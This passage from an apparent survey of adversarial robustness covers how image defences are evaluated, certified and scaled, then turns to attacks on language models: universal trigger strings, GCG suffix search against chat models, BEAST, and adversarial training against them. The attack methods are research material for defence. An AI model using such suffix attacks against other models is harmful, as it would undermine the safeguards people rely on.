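Two of the defences in the table made adversarial training worse. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this happens when masked gradients weaken the attack used during training, because the network then learns to resist only a weak attack.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" found no new technical obstacle behind the failures of thirteen defences. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack built for a different defence without fitting it to their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences.

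### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect, and published guidelines for better tests. Croce and Hein noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get their tests wrong. They therefore introduced AutoAttack, a minimum test that needs no tuning, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020).

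Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget and check at intervals whether most of the recent steps have raised the loss. If not, they halve the step size and restart from the best point so far. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients cannot stop it.

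The two versions of PGD differ in the loss they raise. One uses the ordinary training loss, which has a weakness: if a model is extremely sure of its answer, the computer rounds the slopes to zero. A designer can cause this, even unintentionally, by multiplying all the scores by a large number, which changes no answers. The other version therefore uses

loss = −(z_y − largest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

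where z_y is the score of the correct answer and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and leaves the loss as it was. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD with the ordinary loss left an accuracy of 79.7%, whereas the version with the new loss left 41.2%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for thirteen models and more than 30 for eight. Several defences advertised as the best available were weaker than the network of Mądry and colleagues, whose robust accuracy was only three points below the reported figure. The most robust models all used some form of adversarial training, often with additional data.

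A fixed test still misses some of a defence's weaknesses. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of one version of k-Winners-Take-All from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, which showed that the defence was weaker than claimed, but a tailored attack lowered it to 0.16%. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

RobustBench, the public ranking built on AutoAttack, deals with the problem partly by restricting entry. Croce and colleagues exclude models whose slopes are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that solve an optimization problem for each picture before answering. Such features often defeat standard attacks without making a model much more robust. AutoAttack also flags results that look unreliable, and outsiders can submit stronger attacks, whose results appear beside the standard score. Croce and colleagues admit that the entry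 rules may bias the ranking, since a good defence of an excluded type cannot appear on it, but they preferred a narrower ranking with numbers that people could trust.

### A guarantee from random noise

Certified defences prove that no change to the input within some distance can alter the model's answer, so new attacks within that distance cannot break them. Exact proofs worked only for networks of moderate size. On MNIST they can be precise. For one network trained with certification in mind, Croce and Hein cite a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 93.96%. Randomized smoothing was the first certified defence that worked at ImageNet scale. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for this method.

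The method turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify a picture, g adds random noise to many copies of it, asks f about each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most frequent answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 size below

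R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With only two possible classes, the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and f classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "dog", R is 0.64. At 99%, R is 1.16.

The argument for the formula is short when there are only two possible answers. An attacker who adds δ to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖. All we know about f is that it answers "dog" for a share p_A of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst f consistent with this has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the attack moves the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards it. "Dog" keeps its majority until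 the centre reaches the boundary, which happens when ‖δ‖ equals σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about f.

Smoothing relies on random noise being much easier to resist than an attack. f must classify very noisy pictures correctly, and standard training alone isn't enough for that, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy pictures. Their best ImageNet results were as follows.

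| Certified radius (ℓ2) | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change ten pixels by 80 brightness steps each, or a thousand pixels by 8. If the attacker spreads the change over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, a radius of 0.5 allows only about a third of a brightness step per value, while RobustBench allows four. Adding more noise increases the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognize.

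Certification is also slow. To certify each picture, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet, and they accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Predicting without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but with so few copies g returned no answer 12% of the time.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet make a model secure. A certificate proves that the model gives the same answer for nearby inputs, but not that the answer is right. A classifier that calls every picture a dog would get a certificate for every picture. An attacked picture can also get one, and a user who doesn't know the true label cannot tell it from a clean picture. Certificates guarantee little about rotations and other changes that the chosen distance measures badly, and an attacker who can see the certified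 radii learns where not to search.

The objection about attacked pictures is weaker if the user knows how large an attack can be. If a picture's certified radius is larger than any change the attacker could have made, the original picture lies within that radius. g would then have given the original the same answer, so the attack has not changed the answer. But real attackers seldom keep to a known limit, and the certified radii are often too small to cover all invisible changes. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions.

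### Cleaning the picture first

Purification defences try to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reaches the classifier. PixelDefend, one of the seven ICLR defences with masked gradients, used a generative model, which learns what natural pictures look like. It searched within the budget around the input for the picture to which this model assigned the highest probability, and classified that picture instead. Its designers thought that nobody could attack the whole system at once, because gradients vanish over such a long chain of calculations. Athalye and colleagues got around this by calculating gradients as if purification left the picture unchanged. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

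A similar defence for MNIST, Defense-GAN, replaced each digit with the closest one an image generator could produce. It held up better, with the attack succeeding only 45% of the time. But Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial examples among the images the generator could produce. A perfect search for the closest image would have left these unchanged, so the defence partly worked only because its search was imperfect.

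Diffusion models have since revived the approach. These image generators learn to turn noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. To purify an input, the defender adds enough noise to drown out the attacker's changes, then has the model remove the noise. The classifier can keep its standard training. Too little noise leaves some of the attack in place, while too much destroys details that the model may then replace with wrong ones. Purifying each picture also requires running a large network many times.

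Diffusion purification is hard to test because it combines random choices with a long chain of calculations, two of the features that misled earlier designers. Attacks that average over the noise and follow the slopes through the whole chain have considerably lowered the accuracies first reported. RobustBench also excludes such defences from its standard ranking because it bars random choices. Smoothing can replace the uncertain tests with a proof. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any f, including a diffusion model followed by an ordinary classifier, and a vote over many noisy copies then has a certified radius. The radii are still small, and each picture still takes a lot of computation.

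### Defences and tests since 2024

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, renewed hope that models could be robust without adversarial training. Their classifier takes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from its intermediate layers. It scored well on AutoAttack, but a team that included Carlini, Croce and Tramèr re-tested it later that year, found severe gradient masking, and reported that almost none of the robustness was real.

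This time the attackers also made a mistake. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) points out that their code let some changes exceed the budget of 8/255 by a factor of up to 20, and that the defence keeps some robustness when the attack stays within the limit. A corrected attack still removed most of the accuracy first reported, so the defence is much weaker than its AutoAttack score suggested, but stronger than the first re-test suggested. Checking the size of each change would have caught the error, and published attacks need this check.

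AutoAttack remains the usual reference, but it is slow on large models. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that it took 5.4 hours to test one large classifier on 1,000 pictures. They also object to equating robustness with accuracy under one attack protocol, because future attackers may not follow it. Their alternative checks, without running any attacks, whether the parts of a picture to which the model is most sensitive line up with the visible edges, as they tend to in robust models. Across 38 models, the method agreed with attack-based rankings on 83 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues recommend it as a first screening before a full test. Because it relies on the model's gradients, a defence that masks them could presumably mislead it as well.

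## From 2019: larger image models, with and without adversarial training

Image models grew much larger after the first experiments on size in 2016. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier of the 2010s, has about 26 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs. By 2025 anyone could download image encoders with more than a billion weights, including some trained on about 22 billion images. Instead of training a network for each task, developers now often take a public encoder, leave its weights unchanged, and train a small classifier on its embeddings. A weakness in the encoder can then affect every product that uses it.

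Most of the newer encoders are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a picture into small square patches and produce one embedding for each patch and another for the whole picture. Names such as ViT-L/14 give the model's size, from S (small) to G (giant), and the width of a patch in pixels. CLIP and DINOv2 both come in several sizes. DINOv2, an encoder from Meta, learns from pictures without labels or captions. During training, one copy of the network is given a cropped or partly hidden picture and learns to match the output of a second copy, which is given another view of the same picture. Both CLIP and DINOv2 count as standard training because neither is trained on attacked pictures.

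### White-box attacks on standard models

Large models with standard training lose almost all their accuracy under white-box attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, uses a weaker test than AutoAttack for its main results because AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, leaving too little difference between them to compare.

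An attacker doesn't even need to know what the encoder is for. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked the embedding instead of any particular answer. For a picture x, they looked for a small change δ that minimizes

cos( f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ )

Here f is the encoder and μ is the average embedding of many pictures. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Some encoders' embeddings do not centre on zero, so the comparison would mean little for them without subtracting μ. The search used 50 steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255. In the results below, the typical change in brightness was smaller, about 2.5/255 per value.

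The small version of DINOv2 classified 96.3% of photographs correctly before the attack and 0.1% after it. The next larger version's accuracy fell from 97.0% to zero. CLIP's accuracy fell from 55.95% to 0.03% on a test with a thousand classes, and the right answer was among its five best guesses for 0.21% of the attacked pictures.

The attack also reduced the accuracy of PaliGemma, a vision-language model, although it used only PaliGemma's image encoder and not the much larger language model behind it. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions, and from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions whose answers were neither numbers nor yes or no, where guessing helps less.

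Pulfer and colleagues also tested whether model size helps, using four versions of DINOv2 to find other photographs of the same building. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the matching photographs appear nearer the top of the results.

| DINOv2 version | Weights | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 82.1 | 0.6 |
| ViT-B | 85 million | 85.7 | 1.6 |
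| ViT-L | 303 million | 87.9 | 1.0 |
| ViT-G | 1,136 million | 85.2 | 7.4 |

The largest version did better than the others, but a 54-fold increase in size added less than seven points. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested three sizes of DINOv2 at spotting abnormal pictures after seeing only four examples. Here the smallest version held up best, with a defence in place and PGD changes of up to 8/255. The suggested reason is that a small change to the picture grows as it passes through more layers. Both experiments cover too few models to settle the matter, but they give little reason to expect that size alone would protect an encoder.

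Adapting an encoder to a new task can defeat an attack built on the original. Pulfer and colleagues built attacks on the public version of DINOv2 and tried them on versions they had trained further on ImageNet. When this training adjusted only a small set of added weights, a common way to save money, the adapted model classified 10.4% of the attacked pictures correctly. When it adjusted all the weights, the model classified 92.4% correctly. However, these were transfer attacks, and someone with access to the adapted weights could attack the adapted model directly. Its training would not have protected it against that.

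### Is DINOv2 harder to attack?

One result from image forensics seems to contradict these near-zero scores. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors that distinguish AI-generated pictures from real photographs. Each detector consisted of an unchanged public encoder and a small classifier. With changes of up to 8/255, white-box PGD succeeded in every attempt against the detectors that used CLIP or Swin (a transformer usually trained on labeled pictures), but in 62% of attempts against the one that used DINOv2.

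The researchers also designed an attack that requires knowing a detector's encoder but not the classifier on top of it. The attacker trains a substitute classifier on real and generated images, then uses it to attack the encoder. This worked 100% of the time against CLIP, 99% against Swin and 56% against DINOv2. Attacks made on CLIP or Swin rarely transferred to DINOv2, succeeding 8 to 10% of the time, whereas attacks made on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time against CLIP and 28% against Swin.

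All three detectors had the same task and budget, so the difference is evidence that an encoder's training affects how hard it is to attack. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training makes it represent object structure instead of superficial textures, which may give attackers smaller gradients to follow. They also mention an architectural feature that suppresses stray signals, and their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

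The result also doesn't show that DINOv2 is robust. The attack took only 14 steps, while Pulfer and colleagues took 50 and reduced DINOv2's accuracy to zero. The tasks also differed, since a detector of generated pictures can give only one wrong answer and an object classifier can give many. The 62% figure also understates the attack's harm. Before the attack, the detector ranked a randomly chosen generated picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time. Afterwards it did so 32% of the time, which is worse than chance. The obvious next test would be a longer attack on the same detector.

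### Thirty-six models under milder tests

Larger models do resist some other kinds of change much better. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models, which ranged from 20 million to 2.9 billion weights and had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often six kinds of change made a model misclassify an ImageNet picture that it had got right, and averaged the results. With N for the number of weights, the best-fitting line was

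attack success rate (%) = −13.39 · log₁₀(N) + 141.18

Each tenfold increase in size therefore corresponds to a drop of about 13 percentage points. The formula gives 42% for ResNet-50 and 20% for the largest DINOv2, whose measured result was better, at 10.3%. Beyond about 35 billion weights the formula gives negative percentages, so the trend cannot continue indefinitely.

Data seemed to help too, with a drop of 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in the number of training images. But the larger models in the sample had generally learned from more images, so part of this apparent benefit could come from their size. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both factors together:

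attack success rate (%) = −0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(N) + 137.67

In this version, training on ten times as many images lowers the success rate by less than half a point. The choice of images may matter more than their number. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and did slightly better than the best models trained on 22 billion images from the web. Most CLIP models did worse than expected from the amount of data they were trained on.

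The paper calls its six kinds of change black-box attacks, but nobody optimized any of them against a model. They are:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles, squares and other shapes laid over the picture
- a more varied set of such masks
- pictures of other objects pasted in
- blur, noise and similar corruptions
- drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the same objects

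The study also puts no limit on the size of a change, and many of the changes are obvious, so most are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. Zimmerli and colleagues say someone still needs to test whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

The tests measure a real gap between models and people. Six volunteers sorted masked pictures into ten classes and scored above 93% at every mask strength. With the strongest mask, which was about half opaque, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people recognized.

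### How a model can improve and still fail every attack

The downward trend is compatible with the near-zero white-box scores because only the white-box scores were measured using changes tailored to a model's weights.

In the linear model from the worked example above, a random change of 8/255 to an ImageNet-sized picture typically moved the score by 0.12, while an aligned change of the same size moved it by 47. Suppose a better model of the same kind gives a picture a score of 5 instead of 0.5. Random changes would have to be ten times as large to do the same harm, so the model would do much better on any test with random noise. But an aligned change of less than one brightness step per value would still bring the score down to zero.

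Pulfer and colleagues measured both kinds of change on the same model. The table shows how often the small version of DINOv2 classified photographs correctly.

| Change to the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.3% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 95.8% |
| Contrast doubled | 95.8% |
| Strong blur | 94.5% |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 88.5% |
| Shrunk to 98 by 98 pixels | 88.5% |
| White-box attack on the classifier | 0.0% |

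People can easily see that a picture has been turned on its side or is missing most of its pixels, but those changes lowered the model's accuracy by less than eight points. The attack changed each pixel value by only about 2.5 brightness steps, yet it reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, take a less favourable view of how encoders handle ordinary editing. They applied nine kinds of edit to pictures and measured how far the embeddings of six CLIP and DINOv2 models moved. The embeddings often moved a long way, though less in vision transformers than in older designs of similar size. One edit, a frosted-glass effect, lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. That loss matters to a company that processes users' photographs, but it is tiny compared with the effect of an attack.

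### The same encoders after adversarial training

The clearest sign that training is responsible for the near-zero scores comes from experiments that keep the encoder and change only its training. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) further trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on ImageNet pictures with attacks of up to 4/255. One method trains the encoder to give an attacked picture nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gave the clean picture. The other, which works only for CLIP, trains it to match attacked pictures with text that names the correct class.

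They then gave each encoder a reference picture and two others, and checked whether it agreed with people about which of the two was more similar to the reference. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time. The attacker could change the reference picture by up to 4/255.

| Encoder | Training | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B/16 | Standard | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | Adversarial, by embedding | 90.9% | 72.2% |
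| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Standard | 81.7% | 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Adversarial, by embedding | 87.2% | 65.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Adversarial, by class name | 89.1% | 74.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Standard | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Adversarial, by embedding | 91.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Adversarial, by class name | 91.0% | 79.1% |

A comparatively short period of extra training, with no change to the encoders' size or architecture, raised their accuracy under attack from about zero to between 65 and 79%. Unusually, this adversarial training also improved their accuracy on unaltered pictures. Croce and colleagues note that the same methods make CLIP worse at other tasks, so judging similarity seems to be a favourable case.

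The protection was much weaker on a second collection, which consists of small patches of photographs with various distortions. Under attack, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 14.2% or 21.5% on this collection, depending on the method, and DINO scored 23.7%. These scores are far above the standard encoders' 0.1% but well below what random guessing would score.

### Returns to computing power on CIFAR-10

If adversarial training works and larger models are better at most things, large models with adversarial training might solve the problem. CIFAR-10 is the best dataset for testing this, because researchers have worked on it longest and its images are small enough for hundreds of training runs. The table tracks the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

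| Year | Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The network of Mądry and colleagues | 44% |
| 2020 | A larger network with additional training data | 66% |
| 2023 | A larger network with 50 million synthetic pictures | 71% |
| 2024 | A still larger network with more and better synthetic pictures | 74% |
| 2024 | The 74% network with a modification after training | 75% |

Progress on adversarial robustness was rapid until 2020 and then slowed, even though researchers were using far more computing power. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much the extra computing power helps. They adversarially trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, with between 36 million and 266 million weights each, which took more than ten thousand hours of processor time. They also varied the number of attack steps in training,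 the loss, the length of training and whether the training data included a million synthetic images.

For each level of computing power, they took the most robust model and fitted a curve:

robust accuracy = C · (computing power)^0.01

The exponent is so small that ten times the computing power multiplies accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A model at 60% would rise to 61.4%, while the electricity needed to train it would go up almost ninefold. Taken literally, the formula implies that going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much computing power. That number is very uncertain, because an exponent of 0.015 would also round to about 0.01 and would cut the factor to about 29,000, but even that would be impractical.

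However, the curve covers only models that used extra computation in particular ways. None of the 320 models was trained on more than a million synthetic images, so the extra computation went mainly into larger networks, stronger attacks and longer training on much the same data. Debenedetti and colleagues found that synthetic data was one of the most important influences on robustness, and that model size mattered more once a model had this additional data.

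### Scaling laws with more data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied the effect of increasing the training data along with the size of the model. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures from image generators at seven levels of quality. They measured 233 combinations of model and dataset.

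With perfect synthetic pictures, their main formula for the loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Lower-quality pictures raise both B and E, so a flood of poor pictures cannot make up for a lack of good ones.

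According to the fitted formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic pictures are good. By that measure, the teams behind earlier records had used computing power inefficiently, training networks that were too large on too few pictures. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights with as much computing power as had been used for an earlier record-holding network of 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger one. Using more computing power, they then set a new record of 73.71%, and the same model classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly.

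The formula predicts limited gains from further scaling. The record model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. With roughly ten thousand times as many and perfect synthetic pictures, the predicted loss is 0.53, of which 0.48 would remain however far training was scaled. This corresponds to accuracy leveling off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would require about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips then available.

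An estimate of 10³⁰ extends the curve across about nine powers of ten in which nobody has trained a model, so it is only a guide to the size of the problem. A better training method could also change the curve. The evidence is stronger within the tested range. A second formula with a more complicated treatment of data quality gave similar results, and the main formula correctly predicted the loss of models trained on two sets of synthetic images that were not used to fit it.

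### What people see in the attacked pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the 90% ceiling exists because some attacked pictures no longer show what their labels say, rather than being an accident of the formula. To check, they collected the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that their record model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labeled the attacked versions and then the originals. OpenAI's GPT-4 also labeled the attacked versions.

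On average, the people correctly identified 64% of the attacked pictures, 25 points below their score on the originals. GPT-4 correctly identified 44%. If the people had recognized all 7,371 pictures that the model got right, their accuracy over the whole test would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers then counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some showed nothing recognizable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the attack had in effect produced a picture of a different animal or vehicle.

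| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Record model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Leaving out the 727 invalid pictures raises the record model's score, but the model still trails people by 17 points, so those pictures explain only a minority of its errors.

The human figures are rough. The only three participants were all from the team testing the theory. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and people misclassify some of the unaltered ones too. The attack also targeted the model, not the participants, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against a similar attack aimed at them.

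None of this excuses models with standard training, which fail under changes far too small to make one object look like another.

### Current records

The top score on CIFAR-10 is now 75.28%, reached by changing the record network after training. *MeanSparse* (2024) replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with the average itself, so small disturbances disappear before they reach later layers. In a test with 50 steps of PGD, it raised the network's accuracy from 76.36% to 78.21% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by only 0.05 points.

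Flattening small differences could also mask the gradient. The gain was 1.6 points under AutoAttack, which does not rely on gradients alone, so masking probably doesn't explain all of it. But a gain this small could easily disappear under an attack designed for the method.

*VanillaBench* lists the top RobustBench scores as of July 2026, along with the best accuracy that any model without adversarial training has reached on unaltered images.

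| Test | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

MeanSparse ranks first in all three tests. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024, so the public record has not improved for about two years. The difference between the last two columns overstates the accuracy lost through adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often use different architectures. When *VanillaBench* compares each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the average loss is 8.5 points.

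Robust accuracy has risen more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 in recent years. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported about 47% accuracy under AutoAttack for the best models of its time. In its experiments, a large transformer trained with single-step attacks did worse under a strong attack than a medium-sized one. Adding a second attack step in training put the large model ahead, at 47.6%. A larger model apparently benefits from its size only if the attacks used in training are strong enough.

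The ImageNet score of 62.12% is a record only for RobustBench. Of the 30 ImageNet models in that ranking, 29 used no additional training data, so the ranking is a poor guide to what adversarial training could achieve with pictures from the whole web. AdvXL, a 2024 project, used adversarial training on web pictures with networks of up to about a billion weights. To keep the amount of computation manageable, it trained first on small pictures with weak attacks and then, for a shorter time, on larger pictures with stronger attacks. The CIFAR-10 curves don't show how far this approach could go, because they describe a different kind of network on much smaller pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues name vision transformers on ImageNet as a case that still needs testing.

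## From 2019: language models, their size and the defences tried on them

Language models are well suited to testing the effect of size because some developers have published families of models that differ mainly in size. But attacks on text work differently from attacks on images.

### How an attacker changes a text

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up an embedding for each one. An attacker can calculate slopes for these embeddings, as for the pixels of an image. But a slightly shifted embedding almost never matches another token's embedding, so usually no text could produce it. The attacker has to replace whole tokens instead.

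With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to fill ten positions, far too many to try. Attackers therefore test some substitutions on the model and build on those that work best. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes several ways to find promising substitutions. HotFlip (2018) estimates from the gradient which swaps would change a classifier's answer. TextFooler and BERT-Attack, both from 2020, try synonyms or words that fit the context. Even simple edits, such as swapping letters, can work if the attacker tries enough of them, and they don't require the model's weights.

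Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 budget used for images. Some researchers limit the number of altered letters or words, and others allow only close synonyms. Many recent experiments keep the original text and add a fixed number of tokens, often meaningless ones. Any reader would notice these tokens, so the results are adversarial examples only in the looser sense that the correct answer has not changed.

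*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) studied short strings of tokens that cause errors when added to many different texts. These strings are much like the single pattern that fooled image classifiers on most pictures. The order of the tokens mattered, although several orders worked. Shortening the strings with feedback from a second model made them much more effective against that model. In 2023, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided search for suffixes, extended this work to chat models.

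### Testing many sizes of the same model

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the first large public study of how a language model's size affects its robustness. They mainly used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, so the models differ mainly in size. Howe and colleagues also tested models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights from Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family.

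They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer and training it on 20,000 labeled examples. The six tasks were to recognize spam, judge whether a film review was positive, choose the more helpful of two conversations, choose the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and decide which of two words was longer.

All three attacks add tokens to the end of the text:

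- RandomToken adds ten random tokens, and tries new ones until the model errs or the attack reaches its limit.
- GCG adds ten tokens and improves them step by step using the gradient, so it needs the model's weights.
- BEAST adds 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the most damaging candidates. It uses the model's scores but not its gradient.

The results look like gibberish. In one example, GCG's addition to an ordinary work email begins "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched".

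Howe and colleagues counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The instructions for the password and word-length tasks are to ignore anything after the second password or word, so an addition cannot change the right answer. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a random sample by hand. Some borderline cases may remain. In one published example, BEAST's addition contains an insult, which a person could mistake for part of the conversation being judged for harmlessness.

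### Size alone does not reliably help

On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the attack somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness.

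A model can get better at a task without becoming more robust to attacks on it. On a word-length task, the smallest Pythia model was 87.6% accurate before the attack and the largest was 96.0% accurate, but the larger models were no harder to attack.

The favourable result on film reviews also comes from a light attack. Howe and colleagues ran GCG for only ten steps on reviews and emails, and for two steps on some other tasks, because success rates near 0 or 100% would have hidden the differences between models. More steps raised the success rate smoothly. If ρ is the success rate and κ the attacker's computing power, the fitted curves have the form

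log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

The fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) is the odds of success. If a is 1, ten times the computing power multiplies the odds by ten, so a success rate of 1% would rise to about 9%. It would rise to about 50% with a hundred times the computing power and 91% with a thousand times.

A smaller *a* means the attacker gains less from extra computation. Under GCG, *a* generally fell as Pythia models grew, except on the password and word-length tasks, where size hardly mattered. Under BEAST, larger Pythia models had a higher *a* on the spam task, which favours the attacker.

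### Adversarial training on text

Howe and colleagues then trained the same classifiers against GCG. In each round they attacked 200 training texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. They increased the number of attack steps from 8 to 64 during training because weak attacks soon stopped working.

After five rounds, the attack success rate had fallen from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers usually lose accuracy.

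Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because they use more of it on each example. Models that started out more robust remained so during training, but the gap did not widen.

Size helped more when the attacker moved the added tokens. The models had trained on texts with tokens added at the end. When the attacker inserted tokens 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model resisted the attack reliably, although the researchers ran this compute-intensive test only once.

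Protection also depended on the type of attack used in training. Models of every size trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. Training on random tokens gave much less protection against GCG, lowering its success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models and helping larger ones less.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues looked at how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate (A) and how much the defender has spent on adversarial training (D). For each model, the trend is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, which corresponds to

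A = C · D^s

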